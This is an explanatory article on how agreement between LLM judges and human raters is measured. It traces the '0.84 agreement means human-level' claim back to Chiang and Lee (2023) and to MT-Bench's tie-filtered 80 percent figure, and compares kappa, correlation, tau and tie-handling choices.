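# When an LLM judge's agreement with humans counts as human-level: the 0.84 figure and Chiang and Lee (2023)

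## The claim and the measures behind it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, labels or compares texts in place of a human rater. Most of those texts are outputs of other language models, and there are usually far more than people could read. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a short formula for the procedure. The model receives the text and a context, normally a prompt with the grading criteria, and generates an evaluation, which can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence.

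That formula doesn't ensure that a person would reach the same verdict, so researchers check a sample against human ratings. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe the usual check. Several people rate each record, which is a single item such as a story, an answer or a conversation. The researchers merge the ratings for each record into one gold label, also called a pooled label, and measure how well the judge agrees with it.

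Some researchers go on from such a check to argue that the judge is human-level because it agrees with humans at about 0.84 "pairwise". They cite Chiang and Lee (2023), *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, which gave language models the same instructions, samples and questions as human raters. No particular author makes the argument in exactly these words, so it is fairer to treat it as a pattern of reasoning than to attribute it to anyone.

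The parts of this claim do appear in papers, though. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, call it standard practice to consider a judge reliable when it agrees with people about as well as people agree among themselves. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, makes this comparison. Six annotators labelled 30 model responses each. The judge gave the same label as an annotator in 86.7 percent of 180 comparisons, and two annotators gave the same label in 88.9 percent of 90. The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with humans as humans are with each other. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) cites Chiang and Lee for a similar claim, in a paragraph on papers said to establish that strong judges "hit the human-consensus ceiling".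 *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites them only for the remark that people now use language models widely as evaluators. That use is closer to what the 2023 paper can support, since for individual stories Chiang and Lee computed a rank correlation and not an agreement rate.

### One text or two

An LLM judge can grade a text alone or compare it with another. When grading a text alone, the judge scores it on a scale set by the prompt, commonly 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, or answers a yes/no question. When comparing, it sees two texts and chooses the better one. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models and humans agreed more closely on comparisons than on scores. This is unsurprising because a comparison doesn't require a shared idea of what a 4 means. However, a comparison doesn't show how good either text is, since the judge can prefer one even when both are bad.

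An agreement rate for comparisons means little unless the reader knows how ties were handled. Some prompts force a choice, some allow a tie, and some split the tie into "both good" and "both bad". In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support systems, two LLM judges gave the same verdict 66 percent of the time when ties were allowed, and 82 percent of the time among the comparisons that neither judge had called a tie.

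### Two meanings of "pairwise agreement"

The phrase can refer to pairs of raters or to pairs of texts. Rater-pair agreement is the share of records on which two raters give the same label, averaged over pairs of raters. Preference agreement is the share of two-text comparisons in which the judge and the human prefer the same text. An invented example with four stories rated from 1 to 5 shows that the two measures can give different results.

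| Story | Human A | Human B | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

One measure is how often a pair of raters gives a story the same score. The two humans, A and B, agree on stories 1, 2 and 4, or 75 percent of the time. The judge never matches A and matches B only on story 3, so its average agreement with the humans is 12.5 percent, far below their agreement with each other.

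Agreement can also be measured on pairs of stories. Four stories make six pairs, and each rater presumably prefers the story with the higher score. The judge and A prefer the same story in all six pairs. B has no preference between stories 2 and 3 but agrees with the judge on the other five pairs. If a tie on one side counts as a disagreement, the judge's average agreement with the humans is 11 out of 12, or 92 percent, while the humans' agreement with each other is 5 out of 6, or 83 percent. The same twelve scores therefore put the judge far below human-human agreement (the same measure computed between human raters on the same records) under the previous measure and above it under this one.

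The whole difference comes from the judge's severity, because it marks about a point lower than the humans but ranks the stories in the same order. Something similar can happen with real raters. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), a study of models that grade recorded speech, the judge's rank correlation with humans came within 0.07 of the humans' correlation with each other on five of eight qualities. According to the paper, a quality can pass this test and still show low absolute agreement with the average human score.

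Papers use "pairwise agreement" in several senses, so a reader cannot assume one. The *EUDAIMONIA* percentages compare pairs of raters. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI data analysts by human votes between two analyses, uses the phrase for preferences, and three recent judges matched the human vote in 66 to 67 percent of 500 comparisons. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of AI answers in global health, uses it for both a rank correlation and a kappa. The correlation averaged 0.37 between humans and 0.24 between models and humans, and the kappa averaged 0.32 and 0.22. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI agents, one "pairwise agreement" of 84.7 percent is between two LLM judges.

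### Four measures

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, identifies agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation as the widely reported measures. Correlation has several versions, and two matter most here.

Percent agreement, p_o, is the number of records with matching labels divided by the number of records.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e). Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own label frequencies. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the chance level.

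Pearson's r is the covariance of two raters' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and it does not change if one rater is always a point stricter.

Kendall's tau compares how two raters order every pair of records. When there are no ties, τ = (C − D) / (C + D), where C is the number of pairs both raters put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite order. Tau is then preference agreement over all pairs on a different scale. If p is the share of pairs in the same order, τ = 2p − 1, so a preference agreement of 0.84 is a tau of 0.68. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties.

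For the judge and human A in the table, percent agreement is 0, kappa is −0.23, and both r and tau are 1. The measures differ less on real data, but the choice of measure can still determine whether the reported figure is in the fifties or the eighties. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training AI caregivers, compared one judge with human votes on 400 text pairs. Agreement with the human majority was 81.3 percent, and kappa was 0.64. The judge's score differences had a Spearman correlation (Pearson's r computed on ranks) of 0.66 with the direction of the human votes, and a Kendall's tau of 0.55.

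Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, show that Pearson's r, Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau-b are the same number on yes/no labels, so a paper that reports all three has only one piece of evidence. Kappa is lower than that number (in absolute value) when the judge and the human say yes at different rates. In their worked example, a human says yes to 50 of 100 records and the judge to 60, and they give the same answer on 70. Percent agreement is 0.70, the shared correlation is about 0.41 and kappa is 0.40. On a scale of 1 to 5 the three correlations differ again, and for such scores Rao and Callison-Burch prefer a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

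### Single records and whole systems

All of these measures can be applied to individual records or to averages over many. Record-level correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with human scores across records. A system-level comparison averages the scores of each system's texts, then checks whether the judge and the humans find the same differences between systems. If stories 1 and 2 in the table came from one system and stories 3 and 4 from another, the two systems' averages would be 2.5 and 4.5 for human A, 2.5 and 4.0 for human B, and 1.5 and 3.5 for the judge, so all three would rate the second system higher.

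Averaging usually raises a judge's measured agreement with humans, because errors on single records partly cancel. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports agreement both by sample and by model for the same data. Over 300 samples of model behaviour, the correlation between average human and average judge ratings ran from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. After averaging by model, agreement improved substantially, to 0.78 for guardedness, though it stayed poor for deference. Errors cancel only if they differ from record to record. If a judge consistently favours a feature that one system produces more than another, the error remains in the averages. This may have happened in *DSArena*, where the rankings of AI analysts from judges' votes only loosely matched the ranking from human votes.

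The way of averaging matters even at a single level. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with an easy criterion, on which the judge reaches a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one, on which it reaches 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa near 0.85 by their estimate, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

### What 0.84 has stood for

Recent papers report 0.84, or something that rounds to it, for at least half a dozen different quantities.

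The most literal measure is percent agreement. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment Between User-Generated Ophthalmology Questions and Large Language Model Answers*, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident gave the same accuracy rating on 83.8 percent of records. The judge agreed with the senior ophthalmologist on 89.5 percent and with the resident on 87.5 percent. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, the judge was compared with two human annotators on records where both had agreed. It matched them in 84 to 96 percent of cases, except on one four-way label, where it matched them in 44.9 percent. The annotators agreed with each other on 77.5 percent of labels, so the 84 percent figure leaves out the harder part of the sample.

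In two other studies, the 0.84 is a kappa. Huang and colleagues had five experts and a judge grade how completely 135 formulas recovered a hidden scientific law, using a five-level scale. The judge scored a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84 against the pooled expert label, and pairs of experts also averaged 0.84. In this measure, the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance between the two labels. Exact agreement was only 66.7 percent, but nearly all of the misses were by a single level, and a weighted kappa is a defensible choice for an ordered scale. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of medical question-answering, reports an ordinary kappa of 0.842 between the judge and the human majority, with exact agreement of 87.7 percent. The two kappas are nearly equal, but the exact agreement rates differ by 21 points. The audit computed its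 kappa on only the 146 of 200 records (73 percent) where its two annotators agreed. Over the full sample, the kappa between the annotators was 0.655.

A figure of 0.84 can also be a correlation. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a Pearson's r of 0.84 between judge and human scores at the middle of its three levels of detail.

The remaining two quantities are harder to guess. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Their 0.841 is the share of cases in which the judge agreed with the remaining humans at least as often as a held-out human did. If the judge and the held-out human choose the same argument, they tie, and the tie counts for the judge. On the same data, two humans agreed 56 percent of the time, barely above chance, and the judge matched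 the human majority on 72 percent of pairs. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 0.84 is the modelled accuracy of one human rater, meaning the probability that the rater gives the correct yes/no label. Two such raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens about 73 percent of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). A judge with an accuracy of 0.93 would agree with one of them about 79 percent of the time, so it would look better than human even though its agreement is below 0.84.

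### What the number leaves open

Whether an agreement figure of 0.84 justifies the term "human-level" depends first on what was compared. The figure could measure agreement on exact labels or on the order of texts, on single records or on averages, and on all records or only the easy ones.

Whether a judge's agreement counts as human-level also depends on which humans supply the comparison. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets the bar at 0.801, the average kappa between its own annotators. A score of 0.84 would clear that bar if it were a kappa on the same records, but otherwise comparing the two numbers would show little. How the comparison is made matters as much as who is in it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), judges often seemed to equal or surpass human raters when measured by agreement with a pooled label. This impression reversed when the study used a matched human baseline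 and took further precautions about which records it compared. The baseline was the agreement of a held-out human with the pooled label of the others.

How much agreement a judge needs also depends on its use. The caregiver paper says that its judge does not replace human evaluation and only needs to preserve the order of preferences well enough to compare systems. In the medical audit, the judge graded how significant each contradiction was, with a kappa of 0.385 against humans, and the paper recommends treating those grades as a signal about the whole population of records, not as a ruling on any one of them. A judge may be good enough to identify which of two systems contradicts itself more seriously without being reliable enough to tell a patient which contradiction to worry about.

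## What Chiang and Lee measured in 2023

Chiang and Lee submitted their paper in January 2023, about six weeks after the release of ChatGPT. They wanted an alternative to human evaluation because it is hard to reproduce. Researchers can rarely hire the same raters twice, and raters who return have already done the task. On two tasks, they gave language models and English teachers the same texts and questions and compared the scores. They set no threshold for agreement and report no agreement of 0.84; the only 0.84 in their tables is a standard deviation.

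### The story task

For the larger task, Chiang and Lee took 200 prompts from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write short stories from prompts. For each prompt, they used one story by a forum member and one generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model they had trained further on the forum's stories. They cut all 400 stories to under 150 words. The raters scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammaticality, cohesiveness (how well the sentences fit together), likability (how enjoyable the story is) and relevance to the prompt.

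The human raters were three certified English teachers from a freelance platform, who earned $140 per 200 stories and did not know who had written them. Most researchers in the area used crowd workers. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their crowdsourcing. They also found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could not distinguish GPT-2's stories from human ones, while English teachers clearly preferred the human ones. Chiang and Lee followed this design, so they knew roughly what result to expect from competent raters and could see whether a model rated stories like the teachers or like the crowd workers.

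The four models were T0 (an open model with 13 billion parameters) and three from OpenAI: text-curie-001, the stronger text-davinci-003, and ChatGPT. Every model except ChatGPT rated each story three times, to imitate a panel of three. ChatGPT rated each story once because OpenAI limited the number of queries. The table gives the mean scores, with those for human-written stories before the slash and those for GPT-2's stories after it.

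| Rater | Grammaticality | Cohesiveness | Likability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 3.76 / 3.56 | 4.29 / 3.19 | 3.78 / 2.59 | 3.35 / 2.38 |
| T0 | 2.55 / 2.44 | 2.98 / 3.02 | 3.18 / 3.00 | 2.93 / 2.82 |
| text-curie-001 | 3.19 / 3.23 | 2.82 / 2.82 | 2.85 / 2.86 | 3.06 / 3.01 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.22 / 4.07 | 4.54 / 4.26 | 3.99 / 3.84 | 4.40 / 4.02 |
| ChatGPT | 3.83 / 2.98 | 3.55 / 2.48 | 2.44 / 1.59 | 3.29 / 2.02 |

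Two of the models failed to reliably distinguish the human stories from the others. text-curie-001 gave both groups almost the same average ratings. T0 rated the human stories higher on three attributes, but the differences in grammaticality and relevance were not statistically significant.

Both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT scored the human stories significantly higher than GPT-2's on all four attributes, but the size of the gap varied a lot. On likability, the gap was 1.19 points for the teachers and only 0.15 for text-davinci-003. ChatGPT's gaps, between 0.85 and 1.27 points, were mostly closer to the teachers' than text-davinci-003's were. ChatGPT also scored likability much lower than the teachers did, and its average for the human stories (2.44) was below the teachers' average for GPT-2's (2.59).

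None of this counts against either model under Chiang and Lee's condition for success, which is that the model should give higher scores to the texts that the experts score higher. Only the direction of a difference matters, and they apply the condition to group averages. They argue that an absolute score reflects the evaluator's own bias or beliefs, but that comparisons stay meaningful as long as the same evaluator rates every system.

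The judge's instructions also have to stay the same for its scores to be comparable. When Chiang and Lee told text-davinci-003 that it was a human worker, its average relevance score for GPT-2's stories rose by 0.23, more than the gap between its likability scores for human-written and GPT-2 stories. The human-written stories still scored higher on every attribute under all three versions of the instructions and at all four sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is.

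The teachers' preference for the human stories was less certain on grammar. They had rated all of GPT-2's stories before any of the human ones. The paper's reviewers asked why the two sets weren't mixed, so Chiang and Lee hired three other teachers to rate the 400 stories in random order. The human stories again scored higher for cohesiveness, likability and relevance, but the averages for grammaticality were almost equal, at 3.89 and 3.88. Two of the three new teachers still rated the human stories higher on grammar. A model that does the same therefore agrees with the original teachers, but only arguably with the new ones.

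### Altered news titles

The other task concerned adversarial attacks, which alter a text slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Chiang and Lee used three methods that replace words with synonyms: Textfooler, PWWS and BAE. The altered text is supposed to keep the original meaning but often doesn't, and it can be barely grammatical. For each method, they took 100 pairs of original and altered news titles. Three teachers and ChatGPT rated how fluent a title was and how well the altered version kept the original meaning, both from 1 to 5. An appendix adds ratings from text-davinci-003. As a sanity check, the models also rated how well meaning was preserved in pairs of identical titles. The "Original" row gives these scores.

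| Titles | Teachers: fluency | Teachers: meaning | ChatGPT: fluency | ChatGPT: meaning | text-davinci-003: fluency | text-davinci-003: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.55 | – | 4.32 | 5.00 | 4.33 | 4.56 |
| Textfooler | 2.17 | 1.88 | 2.12 | 2.06 | 3.71 | 2.37 |
| PWWS | 2.16 | 1.85 | 2.42 | 2.49 | 3.62 | 3.21 |
| BAE | 3.01 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 4.16 | 3.69 |

Both models' ratings led to the same main conclusions as the teachers' ratings, that the original titles were the most fluent and that BAE did less damage than the other two methods. The teachers' ratings also give a good reason to use an ordinal condition here. One teacher gave Textfooler's titles an average of 3.36 for fluency, higher than either colleague gave BAE's (2.96 and 1.88), yet all three rated BAE's titles the highest of the three methods.

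The condition works less well when the experts tie. On average the teachers saw no difference in fluency between Textfooler and PWWS, but ChatGPT rated PWWS higher. Chiang and Lee reply that two of the three teachers also rated PWWS higher, so ChatGPT's rating matches the majority. But one of those two rated PWWS only 0.04 higher, at 1.40 against 1.36. The third teacher rated Textfooler 0.40 higher, and text-davinci-003 also rated Textfooler higher. Unless researchers fix a rule for ties in advance, they can usually find some expert opinion that matches the model's ratings.

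### Agreement on individual stories

These comparisons are all between group averages. Chiang and Lee's original manuscript did not check whether the models and teachers agreed on individual stories. They added that check, and the corresponding figures for pairs of teachers, at the reviewers' suggestion.

The table below starts with the teachers' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha corrects for chance and works for any number of raters. It is defined as α = 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the disagreement among the raters and D_e is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the chance level. The last two columns give Kendall's tau.

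| Attribute and writer | Alpha, three teachers | All three gave the same score | Tau, teacher with teacher | Tau, teachers' mean with text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality, human | 0.33 | 20.5% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Grammaticality, GPT-2 | 0.10 | 19.5% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cohesiveness, human | 0.32 | 27% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Cohesiveness, GPT-2 | 0.14 | 17% | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Likability, human | 0.08 | 9.5% | 0.09 | 0.19 |
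| Likability, GPT-2 | −0.21 | 3.5% | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, human | 0.05 | 8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Relevance, GPT-2 | −0.03 | 8.5% | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The teachers agreed poorly. All three gave the same likability score to 3.5 percent of GPT-2's stories, while three people picking scores from 1 to 5 at random would all match on 4 percent. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, reviewed a decade of human evaluations of generated text. In the five papers that used alpha, the lowest value was 0.37, higher than all eight values here. They also quote a common rule that researchers should discard data with an alpha below 0.67.

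Amidei and colleagues think that rule is unsuitable for this kind of rating. Two people can hold different and equally valid opinions of a text's fluency, and a strict rater may still order texts much as a lenient one does. The teachers' relevance ratings may be an example, since their alpha was close to zero while their tau was about 0.4. Amidei and colleagues propose reporting both agreement and correlation. Chiang and Lee cite them to justify using a correlation between the teachers and the model, but don't give an agreement coefficient for that comparison.

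The agreement figures for the models in their results table are easy to misread because they measure each model's agreement with itself, not with the teachers. For example, text-davinci-003 gave three identical likability scores to 68.5 percent of the human stories. Even text-curie-001, which could not tell the human stories from GPT-2's, gave three identical likability scores to 65.5 percent of GPT-2's stories. Its alpha there was only 0.09, because it gave nearly every story about the same score.

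To compare the teachers with text-davinci-003, Chiang and Lee averaged the three teachers' scores for each story, averaged the model's three scores, and computed tau between the two averages over the 200 stories in each group. They did not do this for ChatGPT. The values range from 0.12 for the grammaticality of GPT-2's stories to 0.43 for their relevance, and all are statistically significant. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.12 means that the model and the teachers ranked 56 percent of story pairs in the same order, and 0.43 means about 72 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A preference agreement of 0.84 corresponds to a tau of 0.68, well above every value in the table.

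Chiang and Lee describe these correlations as "weak to strong". The word "strong" comes from a political science text by Botsch, which applies it to any tau of 0.3 or more. On that scale, five of the eight values are weak, one is moderate, and the two for relevance are strong. Somewhat lower thresholds are reasonable for tau than for Pearson's r. *Psychometric properties of the Social Support Scale (SSS) in two Aboriginal samples*, a study of a health questionnaire, notes that values of r are about 1.5 times higher than values of tau, so the usual labels for r don't apply to tau. A tau of 0.3 would then correspond to an r of about 0.45, which is usually labelled medium.

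University course notes also disagree about the labels. In *two basic statistics*, a version of tau counts as strong above 0.25, while *Class 22 Measures of Association* treats 0.5 or above as moderate to strong. Because the labels vary this much, the word "strong" means little, and the teachers' correlation with each other is a better guide.

By that standard text-davinci-003 did worse than a teacher on grammaticality and cohesiveness, about as well on relevance, and better on likability. The comparison still favours the model, because its scores are compared with an average of three teachers' scores, while each teacher's are compared with only one colleague's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* reduces this advantage by using a matched human baseline, which Chiang and Lee did not compute.

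The size of the advantage can be estimated with a formula for Pearson's r, though it is only a rough guide for tau. If three raters have equally spread scores and correlate with each other at r on average, a judge's correlation with their mean is √(3 / (1 + 2r)) times its average correlation with one of them. Dividing by this factor would lower the model's values for likability to about 0.12 and 0.14, slightly above the teachers' 0.09 and 0.12, and its values for relevance to about 0.29 and 0.33, below the teachers' 0.38 and 0.41. So text-davinci-003 probably matched a teacher only on likability, where the teachers barely agreed with each other.

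The paper's closest equivalent to an agreement rate between people and a model comes from interviews held after the rating was finished. Chiang and Lee showed the teachers ChatGPT's scores and explanations for four stories, told them that another teacher had written these, and asked whether they agreed. They report that the teachers mostly agreed. Of the 48 replies, 30 agree (63 percent), two partially agree and 16 disagree. Only one of the disagreements is about relevance. Seeing ChatGPT's scores and reasons first probably made it easier for the teachers to agree than if they had scored the stories again from scratch.

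These results are for models from 2022 and early 2023. Current models are far more capable, but greater capability doesn't always bring closer agreement with human raters. On three software-engineering benchmarks, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* found no consistent gain from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 over older judges such as GPT-4.

### The second 2023 paper

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) examined how the prompt affects a judge's correlation with human ratings. They used ChatGPT as the judge and averaged 20 of its ratings for each text. The texts came from two datasets. SummEval has 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarised the same 100 news articles. Topical-Chat has 360 replies in conversations about a given fact. Both datasets include human ratings, which Chiang and Lee averaged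 over several raters.

Chiang and Lee computed Pearson's r across a whole dataset, for example over all 1,600 SummEval summaries at once, and Kendall's tau separately for each source text. For tau on SummEval, they compared how ChatGPT and the humans ordered the 16 summaries of each article, then averaged the 100 results. Both measures concern individual texts, so this paper doesn't use the earlier paper's group-level condition.

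The comparison prompt came from G-Eval, another early method for judging text with a language model. It contained a list of evaluation steps written by a model and an instruction to output only a score. With this prompt, ChatGPT's Pearson's r on SummEval was between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. When ChatGPT had to analyse the summary before rating it, r was between 0.44 and 0.64. On Topical-Chat, r for groundedness (whether a reply is based on the given fact) rose from 0.31 to 0.58 when ChatGPT had to explain its rating afterwards. Chiang and Lee recommend always asking for an explanation or analysis.

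None of these correlations can serve as a threshold. Chiang and Lee treat a correlation as good if it beats the one from another prompt or comes close to earlier GPT-4 results. They don't report how well human raters correlate with each other, so a reader can't tell whether 0.64 is near the human level or far below it. The best value comes from a 2023 model on one dataset. Since the prompt alone could move the correlation this much, a threshold would also have to apply to a model together with its prompt. Chiang and Lee recommend that users check the method on their own task.

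Two years later, Chiang and Lee, with colleagues at Microsoft, did include a human baseline. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), they had models and four people rate synthetic speech. For sentences spoken in a specified style, pairs of humans had an average Pearson's r of 0.596. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average with the humans was 0.640, and GPT-4o's was 0.355. For role-playing, the humans' average was only 0.253, Gemini's was 0.319 and GPT-4o's was 0.305. They conclude that using models to evaluate role-playing is at least as good as using humans.

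A correlation of 0.305 was thus good enough on one task, while 0.355 was poor on the other. The standard is how well the humans agree with each other on the same recordings, and no fixed number could replace it. This standard is easy to meet when the humans hardly agree, as on role-playing. The models also benefited from averaging, since each of their scores combined five answers.

### The charitable reading and the authors' advice

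The most charitable version of "Chiang and Lee's criterion" is that an LLM judge is acceptable if it reaches the same conclusions as experts. This has some merit, because many evaluations exist only to find out which system is better. The test also rules out some judges, since T0, text-curie-001 and the 2021 crowd workers all failed to show the teachers' preference.

Passing this test, though, only justifies trusting a judge on the task tested and perhaps on similar ones, not on evaluation in general. The story task compared human writers with a small model from 2019, and two current systems may differ by much less. In the speech study, the judges picked out the best system but agreed less consistently with the humans on the order of the three weaker ones. Researchers also still have to ask experts to find out what experts conclude.

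Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, argue that early studies of LLM judges, including Chiang and Lee's, relied mainly on convergent validity, which means that a new measure correlates with an accepted measure of the same thing. Such evidence is only as good as the accepted measure, and they doubt that human ratings of generated text should be accepted as one, because the criteria are often vague and raters interpret them differently. The interviews with the teachers partly support them. One teacher rejected a grammar score from ChatGPT because it had counted punctuation errors, which she did not consider grammar. The instructions did not specify whether punctuation counted.

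Chiang and Lee's advice is more cautious than the criterion. They recommend an LLM judge as a quick check during development, when cost matters. Rating 200 stories cost under $5 with text-davinci-003 and $140 with one teacher. Before deployment, they recommend human evaluation because the eventual users are human. They consider LLMs unsuitable for judging tasks that involve factual knowledge, and they advise researchers not to eliminate human evaluation.

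The criterion and the advice are compatible if "acceptable" means good enough to choose between versions of a system during development, but not if it means that nobody needs to ask humans any more. The paper's statement that its best models "can rate the quality of texts like human experts" encourages the second reading. The same sentence limits this claim to the two example tasks, but citations can easily leave that limit out.

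## Where the benchmark of 80 percent comes from

The benchmark of 80 percent comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), not from Chiang and Lee's paper of the same year. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, "the same level of agreement between humans". LMSYS's blog post accompanying the data, *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), repeated the claim in nearly the same words. The figure depends on leaving out ties, which neither statement mentions.

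### How Zheng and colleagues measured agreement

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered all of them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Raters saw two models' answers side by side and voted for the better one or for a tie.

The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts. Each judged at least 20 randomly chosen questions, which produced about 3,000 votes. They could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, and were told to use the tie button sparingly.

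Zheng and colleagues define the agreement between two types of rater as the probability that one randomly chosen rater of each type will give the same vote on a randomly chosen question. For agreement among humans, the two raters must be different people. This is preference agreement, except that in one of the paper's two setups a shared tie also counts as a match.

That setup includes all votes, so there are three possible verdicts, and two raters who guess at random agree 33 percent of the time. The other setup keeps only the comparisons in which both raters chose a winner, which raises random agreement to 50 percent. The table gives the results, with the number of comparisons in brackets.

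| Raters compared | With ties: first question | With ties: follow-up | Without ties: first question | Without ties: follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 63% (721) | 67% (707) | 81% (479) | 82% (474) |
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% (1,343) | 66% (1,325) | 85% (859) | 85% (864) |
| GPT-4 (scoring answers singly) and a human | 60% (1,280) | 59% (1,285) | 85% (739) | 84% (776) |
| Claude-v1 and a human | 54% (1,341) | – | 85% (648) | – |

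Two humans agreed about 80 percent of the time when neither called a tie, but only about 65 percent of the time across all votes.

The paper describes GPT-4's 85 percent as "even higher" than the 81 percent between humans, but "about the same" would be fairer, because the lead is too small to mean much. The margin of error on the difference would be slightly more than four points even if every comparison were independent, and the comparisons aren't, because one person's vote can appear in several of them. With ties included, GPT-4 was three points ahead of the humans on the first question and one point behind on the follow-up.

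The human figure also comes from only part of the benchmark. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), a study of how consistently LLM judges repeat their own verdicts, found that just 761 of the 2,400 MT-Bench comparisons have two or more human ratings. The two figures are therefore based on partly different data. Since the raters received their questions at random, the difference probably adds noise rather than bias.

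Chatbot Arena, the other dataset in the paper's title, has no figure for agreement between humans. It is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote on the answers. On about 3,000 of these votes, GPT-4 agreed with the user 64 percent of the time with ties included and 87 percent without them. Each vote came from the user who had held the conversation, so there was no second human vote to compare it with. The claim that GPT-4 agrees with humans as well as they agree with each other therefore applies only to MT-Bench.

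### What counts as a tie

Human judges record a tie by pressing the tie button, but GPT-4's ties often come from a control for position bias. LLM judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so Zheng and colleagues showed the judge each pair twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. If the verdict flipped, they recorded a tie.

Verdicts can flip very often when the order of the answers is swapped. In a deliberately hard test with two similar answers to each question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65 percent of the time. Claude-v1 did so only 24 percent of the time, and in 75 percent of cases it chose whichever answer came first.

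Removing the ties therefore removes comparisons where a person saw no clear winner and those where the judge's choice depended on the order of the answers. These make up about a third of the data, whether the raters are two humans or GPT-4 and a human. The published counts imply that both raters had called a tie in only about three in ten of the discarded comparisons. In the rest, one of them had picked a winner.

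The procedure differs slightly between people and models because each person saw a pair in one order and voted once. If someone tends to choose the answer on the left, all of those votes stay in the data, while GPT-4's verdicts are dropped when they change with the order. This gives GPT-4 some advantage in the setup without ties, though the paper has no data on how often people would have changed their votes if the order were reversed.

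### Does the filter create the high figure?

Wu and Aji (2023) raised this objection in *Style Over Substance*, after getting very different results. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length and adding factual or language errors. Crowd workers, 20 experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 then compared the versions in pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.08 between the crowd workers and the experts, 0.11 between GPT-4 and the crowd workers, and 0.09 between GPT-4 and the experts, all close to chance.

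Wu and Aji say their results conflict with the 80 percent figure because Zheng and colleagues removed ties and inconsistent votes, while Wu and Aji kept all votes. They note that agreement in the earlier paper is only about 60 percent when those votes are included, which they call "slightly better than random guessing".

They are right that the filter produces the high number, but "slightly" is too harsh. Random guessing scores 33 percent when ties count, and 60 percent is nearly twice that. Different tie rules are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their answers all came from one model and often differed only in a planted error that people may not have noticed.

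The objection also has a good reply, at least for GPT-4. The filter applied to the human votes too, and it raised both agreement rates by about the same amount. On the first question, agreement between humans rose from 63 to 81 percent, and agreement between GPT-4 and a human rose from 66 to 85 percent. The filter therefore didn't create the parity, which also holds when ties are included.

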